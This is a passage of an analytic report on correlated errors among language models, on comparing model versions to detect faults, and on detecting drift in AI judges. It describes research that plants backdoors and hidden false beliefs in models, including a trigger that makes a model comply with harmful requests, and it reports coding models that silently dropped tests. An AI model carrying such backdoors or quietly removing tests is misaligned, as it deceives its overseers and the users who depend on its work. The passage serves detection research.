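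The same reconstruction suggests that checking for disagreement would work better than voting. In 4,590 of the 5,406 failing groups, the third program is right but the other two outvote it. A system that stopped whenever its programs disagreed would detect the fault in those groups. The other 816, fewer than 5% of all groups, consist entirely of programs with the shared fault and would fail undetected.

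The missile program is only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%.

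Changing the model helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the style of prompt made hardly any difference. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the potential gain in groups of three. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. Programs by GPT-OSS passed every test for a problem 98% of the time, and groups that mixed them with programs by GPT-4.1 mini did so 97% of the time. These rates cover only programs that had already passed three basic tests.

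Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, most of the 34 faulty programs made the same error. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged. The programs failed in 16 different patterns, which made their mistakes look more varied than they were.

### Could bad questions explain the correlations?

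All these measurements rely on an answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are both marked wrong and seem to share an error. Hard questions also make models fail together, but those failures are real, and a user who compares the models is just as badly misled whatever the reason for the overlap. Ambiguous questions lie in between, because the models may share a defensible reading that differs from the key's.

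A few faulty keys can have a large effect. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of questions, and the key is wrong on 2%. Assume that no wrong answer happens to match a faulty key. Each model then counts as wrong on

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 6.8%

of the questions, and both count as wrong on

0.98 × 0.05² + 0.02 × 0.95² = 2.05%.

Faulty answer keys can give two accurate models an apparent error correlation of 0.25 when the true correlation is zero. In 88% of the cases where both models seem wrong, they have given the same right answer. If the models err on 30% of questions instead, the same faulty keys produce an apparent correlation of only about 0.01. Faulty keys could therefore make accurate models look more alike than weak ones, which is the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues report.

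Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained their trend. They found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant factor. This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but the check did not test the answer keys.

Kohli's data allow a more controlled test because each item has a hundred labels, which show how much people disagree about it. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by that disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors within the groups, which preserves only the overlap that comes from some groups being harder than others. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Ambiguity therefore explains little of the correlation, but items that people find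 easy may still be hard for every language model.

Results from Gorbett and colleagues suggest that faulty answer keys are not the main reason models' errors correlate. One of their five datasets consists of simple curated statements, such as comparisons of numbers, and has almost no labelling errors. Another, TruthfulQA, has the noisiest labels of the five. If faulty labels were the main cause, errors should correlate more on TruthfulQA, but they correlated less. The correlation between the models' text answers was 0.28 on the clean dataset and 0.24 on TruthfulQA. For probes, it was 0.36 and 0.19.

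Researchers can check the programming experiments even more directly, because they can read the code and find the mistake. The circle error in Ron and colleagues' experiment is a real mistake, but a smaller group of failures arose because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure angles near a threshold. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because each has a precise specification and one correct behaviour. They also tested ordinary inputs separately from extreme ones, such as the largest input allowed. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts, compared with 72% on extreme inputs, so the overlap did not depend on extreme cases.

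The objection is strongest for questions that nearly every model gets wrong, because flawed questions are concentrated among them. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten legal questions that the fewest models got right. Two asked about a document that the models had not received, and one depended on a ruling too recent for their training data. Another was ambiguous, one concerned contested doctrine, and one contradicted itself ("thirty percent (10%)").

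The co-failure rate among the 67 models is therefore less certain than the average correlations. It rests on 17 problems, and if five of those had faulty answer keys, the rate would be 0.036 instead of 0.052. About nine of the 17 would have to be faulty for the rate to fall to the predicted 0.023, and correcting them would lower the prediction too. The controls suggest that bad questions inflate some of the figures, especially for the strongest models, but do not create the correlation.

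### When a second model helps

Majority voting improves accuracy only if the models are of similar quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

The study then limited the comparison to six models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated samples from the best model and 0.42 for different models. Combining three different models beat combining three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average, and the gain was positive in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated (0.59), the gain was 2.0 points and might have been due to chance.

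A second model that only flags possible errors can be weaker than the first, because it never overrules a right answer. But its errors still matter. Suppose the first model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and that whenever both models are wrong they give the same answer.

| Second model's errors | Errors shared with the first | Disagreements to review | First model's errors found | Wrong answers among those agreed |
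|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 of 92 (6.5%) |
| 20 | 3 | 24 | 7 | 3 of 76 (3.9%) |
| 40 | 8 | 34 | 2 | 8 of 66 (12.1%) |

The model with 20 errors finds more of the first model's mistakes than the one with 10, because its own errors fall mostly on other questions, but it also produces three times as many disagreements to review. The model with 40 errors confirms 8 of the 10 wrong answers but only 58 of the 90 right ones, so an answer on which the two models agree is more likely to be wrong than an unchecked answer. Agreement should raise confidence only if the second model confirms a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

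Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, found that real second models can meet this condition. They first tried to detect made-up answers to factual questions by comparing repeated samples from one model. A neural network trained to extract as much as possible from those comparisons did hardly better than existing methods, so there was little left to gain from the samples alone. Adding answers from a second model clearly improved detection, sometimes even when the second model was weaker than the first.

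To save money, Xue and colleagues also designed a version that consults the second model only when the first model's samples are moderately consistent. If they agree strongly, it accepts the first model's answer. This keeps most of the benefit on average, but the second model never checks errors that the first model repeats in every sample.

Models that have rarely made the same mistakes can also acquire a shared fault later. Suppose the shop adds an assistant from another developer, and its mistakes have rarely matched those of the shop's current one. If the shop then fine-tunes both on the outdated returns policy, both will answer "14 days".

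## Does comparison with an earlier version reveal the change?

If the shop kept an old copy of either assistant, it can use that copy to detect the outdated returns policy that both assistants have since learned. The old copy still answers 30 days and the updated assistants answer 14, so the change is visible even though the current assistants agree.

In the notation used earlier for judges, an assistant's answer is q + c + u, with c now standing for the error that all copies of one version share. Subtracting the old version's answer from the new version's leaves

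(c_new − c_old) + (u_new − u_old).

Averaging several answers from each version removes most of the second bracket and leaves the change in the shared error. The true answer q cancels, so the comparison works even on questions whose answers nobody can verify. For the same reason, the comparison does not show which version is right. The difference is −16 whether the shop's real policy is 30 or 14 days.

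### Comparing answers

The simplest method is to give both versions the same prompts and compare their scores. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that does this for text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. The tool builds a fixed set of test pairs, each an input and an altered copy, with a rule for how the two outputs should relate. It stores the last accepted version's results, runs each new candidate on the same pairs, and compares how often the two versions follow the rules. It counts only pairs whose original input both versions label correctly, to keep ordinary mistakes out of the comparison. If the candidate's rate is lower than the accepted version's by more than a set limit, the tool flags a regression.

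Small changes are much easier to detect when both versions get the same prompts. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 68.5%, and a team wants to measure the drop with a standard error of 0.5 points. If each version answers its own random set of questions, the team needs about 17,000 questions per version. If both answer the same questions, only those whose result changes add to the uncertainty. If 3.25% of questions go from right to wrong and 1.75% go from wrong to right, the change per question has a variance of 0.05 − 0.015², or about 0.0498, and roughly 2,000 questions are enough.

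Comparison with an earlier version can catch abrupt faults. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined how models handle tests inside the code they work on. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 kept all the tests embedded in Python documentation, Haiku 3.5 removed every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. Anyone who ran the same files through Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5 and counted the remaining tests would have seen the regression.

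But a fixed test finds only the differences its designers thought to measure. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used language models to look for unexpected ones. They gave two models the same 1,000 prompts, drawn from real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two answers. They then grouped similar differences, had a language model summarise each group in a sentence, and attributed the behaviour to the model that most examples in the group pointed to. A judge checked each summary against answers to 500 new prompts.

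This worked well on a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. According to the method's output, the fine-tuned model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge found this behaviour in only 17 of 500 new pairs of answers (3.4%), but attributed it to the right model every time. The method also detected that answers had become much shorter, and a count confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. It found an undocumented change in formatting between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with the share of answers containing tables rising from 0.7% to 13.9%.

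The method failed on a Gemma model whose fine-tuning had taught it to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. It detected real side effects of the fine-tuning, namely shorter, less detailed answers and more factual errors, but not the assumption. A second method, which compares the answers by the features they activate inside another model, missed it too. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and that even on those prompts it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

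Adding more random prompts would help only slowly. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a single example would give the method little to group. Prompts chosen to bring out a particular fault are far more efficient, but someone must already suspect the fault to choose them.

### Comparing probabilities

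Fine-tuning can make a word more likely without making it likely enough to appear in the answers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such traces in the *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a text x and a token v, they compute

Δ(x, v) = logit_new(x, v) − logit_old(x, v).

With the recommended settings, both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, the method records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most between the earlier model and the later one. It then reports the 100 tokens recorded most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score in the middle of an unrelated news story. That wouldn't change what the model writes, but over thousands of positions, "cake" becomes one of the most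 frequently recorded tokens.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about reward models (models that score answers during training). One pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. Other texts brought out other beliefs. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that name a colour.

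That is a good result for a method that doesn't require knowing what to look for, though it misses many of the beliefs. The researchers also had the full list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor who saw only "math" or "Tech" would know roughly where to look but not what was wrong. The method also requires access to the logits of both models, and the models must divide text into the same tokens.

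### Looking inside the models

Comparing a model with its original version can sometimes reveal a backdoor even to a tester who does not know the trigger. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B and compared each copy with the original. One backdoor made the model mention whales in 94% of its answers to prompts containing a certain string and in none of its answers to prompts without it. Diff Mining, a comparison method, ranked "whale" first even though it used only ordinary text without the string.

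The researchers also compared the models' weights by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and extracting the main directions of the change in each layer. They translated each direction into words by estimating how a push in that direction would affect the model's output. In 11 of 12 tests, the best version of this method listed a word that named the hidden behaviour among its first ten. No method found every backdoor, and each missed some that the researchers had built to evade it.

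Tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues also show that a comparison can find a change and still suggest the wrong conclusion. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but taught it to refuse every time. In one of two training set-ups, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off. They note that a model legitimately fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably also produce "whale" at the top of the list.

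The tests made detection easier because backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. A real attacker might hide far fewer in a large, legitimate dataset, and the main directions of change would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

Looking inside can also produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes *model diffing*, the search for features or circuits that differ between two models. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Current methods that break a model's activity into separate features cannot distinguish this from a new feature, so a concept the old model already had may look like something the fine-tuning added. They recommend treating such findings as hypotheses that need further tests.

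### When the reference has the same fault

All these methods subtract one model from another, so they cancel out whatever the two have in common. If c_old equals c_new, the difference is zero no matter how large the error is.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* reports that three successive versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.1 and 4.5) dropped every test function when they wrote Rust code. Comparing 4.1 with 4, or 4.5 with 4.1, would have shown no change. Comparing versions could reveal the fault only after the release of Opus 4.6, which kept all 28 tests. Counting the tests in the output would have revealed it at any time.

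A reference model trained on the same contaminated data is not clean either, even if it is older or smaller. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted worked in models of every size they tested. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that their reference model is clean, and in their tests it was free of the planted behaviours. The assumption would fail for the agents that Hu and colleagues trained, because the agents' base models were already poisoned. Comparing one of those agents with its base model would mainly have shown the effects of the later, clean training.

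Comparison with the shop's old copy can reveal the outdated returns policy, but not a mistake that predates the copy, such as a wrong delivery charge. The copy also has to keep its old prompt if the fault might be there, as the Claude Code case showed, and its old documents if the fault might be in them.

### Baselines that move

*Alteron* compares each candidate with the last accepted version, so its baseline moves forward at every release. This rolling baseline is convenient because the previous version is usually at hand and most of the differences are recent, but it can hide slow change. Suppose a model starts at 90% accuracy and loses 1.5 points in each of eight releases. A rule that blocks any drop of more than 2 points from the previous version would pass all eight, and the model would end at 78%. The same rule applied to the original version would block the second release, which is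 3 points below the original.

Measurement noise makes the rolling comparison even weaker. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 points, whether the versions are one release apart or eight. A drop of 1.5 points between consecutive releases is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the total drop of 12 points over eight releases is more than eight times the standard error.

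A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. After eight releases, the current model differs from the original in many ways that the developers intended, and someone has to separate those from the faults. Comparing only with the original also doesn't show which release caused a problem. A fixed baseline would have shown the total rise in creature metaphors in OpenAI's models, but a rolling one would have been needed to see how much each release added. The original model must still be able to run, because its saved answers are enough to repeat an old test but not to answer a new question about an old fault.

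Physicists had the same problem with the kilogram. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris, the international prototype. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) rarely took it out of its safe and used working copies for everyday calibrations. After 1992, it compared those copies with one another and corrected the ones that had drifted most from the group. In 2013 it estimated the uncertainty of this method at 7 micrograms. When it weighed the copies against the prototype again in 2014, it found that the unit they maintained was off by 35 micrograms. All the copies had lost mass, and comparing them with one another could not reveal the loss they shared.

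BIPM has since set aside three standards that it uses only once every five years, and it cleans and washes them beforehand to restore the mass they had in 2014. These standards are a fixed baseline, protected from the wear of daily use.

The prototype itself was harder to check. Over the decades, its official copies seemed to grow heavier relative to it, and according to EurekAlert!'s *the International Prototype of the Kilogram (IMAGE)*, no one really knows why. The weighings could not show whether the copies had gained mass or the prototype had lost some, and by definition the prototype always weighed exactly one kilogram. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a constant of nature, the Planck constant, so the prototype's mass can now differ from one kilogram. By the 2026 consensus value that BIPM reports, it is 12 micrograms less. The shop's comparison uses the old model as its standard,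 as the prototype once was, so finding out whether that model is right also takes something other than its copies.

### How far a model moved

Developers often measure the distance between a model and a reference during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a model learns to raise a reward based on people's preferences. A common version of the method also penalises the model for moving away from a reference, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

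E[r(x, y)] − β × D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is an answer that the model writes, r is its reward, E is the average over such answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference's probability. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.

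It measures how far the model moved but not whether the move was bad. Suppose the reference answers "30 days" with probability 0.9 and "14 days" with probability 0.1, and training reverses the two. With natural logarithms, the divergence is

0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) = 0.8 × log 9,

or about 1.76. The formula contains nothing about the shop's policy, so the value is the same whether training has introduced an error or corrected one.

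The average over prompts can also be small when a serious fault is rare. For example, if a model used to open half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and now uses "Sure" 90% of the time, this harmless change alone gives a divergence of about 0.37 on every prompt. A backdoor with a divergence of 20 on the one prompt in 100,000 that contains its trigger would add only 0.0002 to the average. Ranking individual tokens by divergence instead of averaging still misses the backdoor if the prompts lack the trigger, and it tends to bring up trivial differences. Kempf and colleagues used divergence and found the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but most of these disagreements concerned formatting.

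A penalty of this kind can even preserve a fault. If the reference model already flatters users, a model that stops flattering them moves away from the reference and incurs the penalty. The reward then has to favour honest answers strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Small faults among ordinary changes

Even with a clean, fixed reference, a small fault has to stand out from everything else that changed between two releases. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much else changes between releases in four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They tested three successive generations of each line, all with 12 billion parameters or fewer, on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. They averaged each score over three prompt wordings. With two release steps per line, this gave eight steps and,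 across the five benchmarks, 40 changes in score.

Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 points, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. To see how much of this could be chance, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models whose accuracy did not change between generations. Those scores moved by only 2.2 points on average, so most of the variation reflects real differences between the releases on these tests.

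Comparing a model only with a fixed early version can miss changes that would show up in a comparison with the version just before it. Qwen's score on a test of social bias, for example, rose from 40.7% in the first generation to 65.0% in the second, then fell to 43.0% in the third. Comparing the third generation with the first would have shown a gain of 2.3 points and hidden both changes.

Suppose contaminated data lowered a new model's truthfulness score by 2 points. If scores usually move by several times that much between versions, the overall change gives no reason to suspect the data, and an improvement elsewhere in the training may more than cancel the loss. A stricter limit would not solve this. Based on the scores Fan and colleagues published, a rule that blocked any release losing more than 2 points on any of the five benchmarks would have stopped six of the eight releases. A 5-point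 limit would still have stopped five. A 10-point limit would have let through all but one, along with any fault that lowered scores by less than that.

These releases often differed in training data and in how they divide text into tokens, and some also differed in size. Smaller updates to one model might vary less, although the five steps without a change in size still averaged 7.7 points. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions. The results don't extend to larger or commercial models without new measurements.

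A control like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues trained avoids most of this variation, because it differs from the suspect model only in the answers to the triggered prompts. Two public releases rarely differ so little. A user who has only the releases can still compare answers to individual questions instead of total scores. The shop's faulty update might leave the overall score unchanged, but the answer about returns would change from "30 days" to "14 days" in every copy.

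## When a score moves, did the model change or the judge?

Comparing two versions by their scores works only if the judge stays the same, but the provider of an AI judge may update it. If the judge gave the shop's assistant an average of 8.0 out of 10 last month and 7.5 this month, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this the "evaluator-replacement ambiguity".

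In the notation used earlier for judges, the average score over many answers is q + c, where q is now the answers' average quality and c the judge's average error. From one month to the next, the score changes by

(q_new − q_old) + (c_new − c_old).

The score shows only the sum of the two brackets. To isolate the judge's part, a team can save a set of answers and have both versions of the judge score them. The answers are the same, so the first bracket is zero.

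### What happens when a judge is updated

Sunkavalli used this design in *LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026). Twelve models scored the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
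| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet line. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups, its recorded scores would have dropped by 133 points. Subtracting each version's average error on 100 human-scored essays would have removed the drop on average, leaving a typical error of about 7 points.

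Teams often choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but correlation is a poor way to detect such a shift. Subtracting 133 points from every essay's score would leave the correlation unchanged. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, it even rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. Sunkavalli also tracked a measure of agreement that does respond to the level of the scores, and had predicted that it would stay the same too. It moved in four of the five pairs, so it would have given some warning, but it would not have shown whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would also have detected four shifts, each with a probability of at least 86%, and would have shown their direction.

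Updating a judge can change which items rank highest, as well as the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer judges score machine learning research proposals. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 in October 2026 changed 59% of the selection when they picked the top 30% of 300 proposals. The new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so at most 7% could have scored higher. At least three-quarters of the new top 30% therefore came from a tie and depended on how the software broke it.

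The 59% overstates the effect of the update because the old judge was already inconsistent. When Zhang and Yang reran it on the same proposals, 38% of its selection changed. After accounting for this kind of noise in both judges, they attributed about 14 percentage points of the turnover to the update.

A consistency check would have favoured the new judge. Running it twice changed only 2.7% of its selection, because the software broke the same ties in the same way each time. The new judge still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones; only its final scores were uninformative. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in those scores, and the same model's scores did not lose their spread when it judged computer code.

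Zhang and Yang also tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73. Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. Adding a constant to every score cannot correct for that, and Zhang and Yang recommend doing so only if the order of the items has stayed the same. If the order has changed, they advise rescoring the items or keeping the old judge. If the new judge gives nearly every item the same score, they advise against using it at all.

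Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models as judges and found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine tests. Judges with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, however. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied judges that grade how well a passage answers a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human grades more often than version 3.1, but it also got wrong some passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. The effect of changing models also depended on the prompt. On one set of passages, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement with human grades from 56% to 36% under one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% under another.

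### Using anchors to watch the judge

All these researchers knew when the judge had changed. A team that uses a judge over the internet may not know, because the provider can change the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, June 2026) presents a method for this situation that uses anchors, which here are answers that people have already rated.

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside the anchors and has the judge score all of them. It records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings.
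2. For every five new answers from the product, the current judge re-scores one anchor, drawn at random.
3. A running test compares the gaps on these anchors with the recorded average and raises an alarm if the judge seems to have moved.
4. Another running test raises an alarm if the scores of the product's new answers fall. To save money, a cheaper model scores all of them and the main judge only 30%.
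5. A rule combines the two alarms into a verdict of "none", "system" (the product) or "judge".

The anchors and their human ratings don't change when the product does, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the judge. The anchors measure the bracket c_new − c_old separately from the other bracket.

The test in step 3 works like a series of bets. With scores and ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, Li converts each gap to

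g = (judge's score − human rating + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 when the two are equal. Let g₀ be the average of g at the start. An imaginary gambler who suspects that the judge has become harsher begins with a wealth of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies that wealth by

1 + λ(g₀ − g).

The stake λ may depend only on earlier anchors, and a cap on it keeps the wealth from going negative. If the judge now scores lower than before, g tends to fall below g₀ and the gambler's wealth grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, using g − g₀ instead of g₀ − g. Li's main dataset rates answers on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there are ten gamblers, two per criterion. The alarm goes off when any gambler's wealth reaches 100.

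Suppose a judge becomes harsher by 0.15, so that g falls by 0.075, and a gambler stakes λ = 1.5. If every anchor showed exactly this drop, each would multiply the gambler's wealth by 1.1125, and the wealth would pass 100 after 44 anchors, or about 220 new answers. Real gaps vary and the gambler has to learn how much to stake, so detection takes longer. In Li's experiments, a change of about this size on the most affected criterion took a median of 370 answers to detect.

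### Why the team can look at any time

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. Repeating the test raises that chance. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A monitoring system may test hundreds of times, and it stops to raise an alarm just when the data look most unusual.

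The betting test avoids this because a gambler cannot expect to profit from a fair game by choosing when to stop. While the judge is unchanged, g equals g₀ on average, so each bet is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching 100 and has probability p of ever getting there, those successes alone contribute 100p to the expected wealth. That total cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1%. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole run of bets, so the team can check after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm. For ten gamblers, the total risk is at most 10%.

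Li compared the betting test with what the paper describes as standard industry practice. That practice is to run an ordinary 5% test on a rolling window of recent gaps and repeat it after every new anchor. On simulated streams in which the judge never changed, the rolling test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, compared with 3% for the betting test. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the rolling test's rate was 67%. A more careful classical detector, which Li tuned on extra streams without a change, kept false alarms to 8% on the main dataset, but it detected a real, subtle change of judge in only 8% of runs.

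### Which alarm should the team believe?

A harsher judge also lowers the scores of the product's new answers, so it can set off the product alarm before the anchor alarm. Li's rule therefore includes a waiting period of a set number of answers after the product alarm. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, during the waiting period, or on its own. The verdict is "system" if the product alarm goes off and the waiting period ends without an anchor alarm.

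Li tested the rule on two real changes of judge. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rule returned "judge" in all 60 runs, which were simulated streams built from the same two sets of scores. The newer model was also more lenient, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so this change could not have made the product look worse. The result shows that 200 anchors were enough to detect a subtle shift, but it hardly tests whether the rule can tell the two causes apart. On the summaries, the rule returned "judge" in 50 of 60 runs and missed the change in the other ten.

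The harder test kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered the product's scores. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the verdict was "judge" in 110 of 120 runs and "system" in the other ten. With a wait of 50 answers, the number of "system" verdicts rose to 29. On the summaries, the prompt shifted scores further, which made the change easier to detect. All 120 verdicts there were "judge" at the 300-answer wait.

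The method can mislead if there are too few anchors and they are scored too rarely. In a simulation with a large artificial shift in the judge, Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and re-scored them a quarter as often. The product alarm then usually went off first, and the rule wrongly returned "system" in 48 of 60 runs.

In 60 of the 120 runs, Li both changed the judge and made the product worse. The rule returned "judge" in 53 of them, and Li counts these among the 110 correct verdicts because scores from a changed judge are no longer evidence about the product. The method does not try to determine whether the product changed too, so a team that took "judge" to mean the product was fine would have missed a real decline in all 53.

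A shared update creates this situation. Suppose the shop fine-tunes both its assistant and its AI judge on the outdated returns policy. The assistant now answers "14 days" and the judge marks it correct, so the product's scores may not fall. If enough of the anchors concern returns, the judge's scores on them will diverge from the human ratings and the verdict will be "judge". The shop would then know that it couldn't trust its scores, but it would still have to retest the assistant with a sound judge to find the assistant's fault.

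### When people become harder to please

The anchor method treats human ratings as fixed, but Li warns that they can go out of date as standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (November 2026) measured such a change on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time, because the developer either offered them as fixed, dated versions or had published their weights.

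For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Eighteen of the unchanged models had enough votes for a separate analysis. Seventeen of them appeared to get significantly worse, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the eighteen. Someone tracking only one of these models could easily have concluded that its developer had made it worse.

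Chen and colleagues then used the other models as references. For each of the eighteen models, they estimated how much the share had risen each month on pairs that did not include that model, and subtracted this from the model's own results. For example, if a model's share rose by 7 points over five months while the share on other pairs rose by 6, only 1 point would remain. This adjustment reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a significant downward trend.

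Since the models were fixed, the shared rise had to come from the voters, their prompts, or the way the website presented and ran the models. The evidence points mainly to the voters. Individual voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Voters who joined later were also harsher in their first vote. Accounting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts reduced the overall trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the rise also appeared during periods when the website's design did not change. However, the data did not include the text of prompts or answers, so the researchers could not check how people judged identical answers at different times. They also could not tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at noticing flaws.

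In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes for one answer over the other showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes on the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month. A voter applies the same standard to both answers, so a higher standard doesn't necessarily change which one is better.

A stable score can also hide changes in both the models and the judges. Across all models on the site, including new ones, "both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of the total in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved over that period. An average model from the end would have been expected to score about 78% against one from the start, with a tie counting as half a win. The share of "both are bad" votes barely changed because voters also became harsher, which roughly offset the improvement in answers.

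The shop could apply the same correction to complaints by continuing to send a random share of customers to its old assistant. If complaints rise equally for the old and new versions, the update is probably not the cause, but if they rise only for the new version, it probably is. As in any comparison with an old version, the old assistant must keep its old documents too. If both assistants look up the returns policy in the same document and someone replaces it with an outdated copy, complaints will rise equally for both, and the shop may wrongly conclude that its customers have become harder to please.

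## Can shared errors be found without knowing the right answers?

Human ratings can expose a judge that has changed, but they cost money and go out of date. A logical check needs no ratings. Gorbett and colleagues use *complement pairs*, which are pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Two checkers each judge both claims separately. A checker that accepts both has made a mistake, whichever claim is true. If both checkers accept both claims, each has accepted the false one, so they must share an error.

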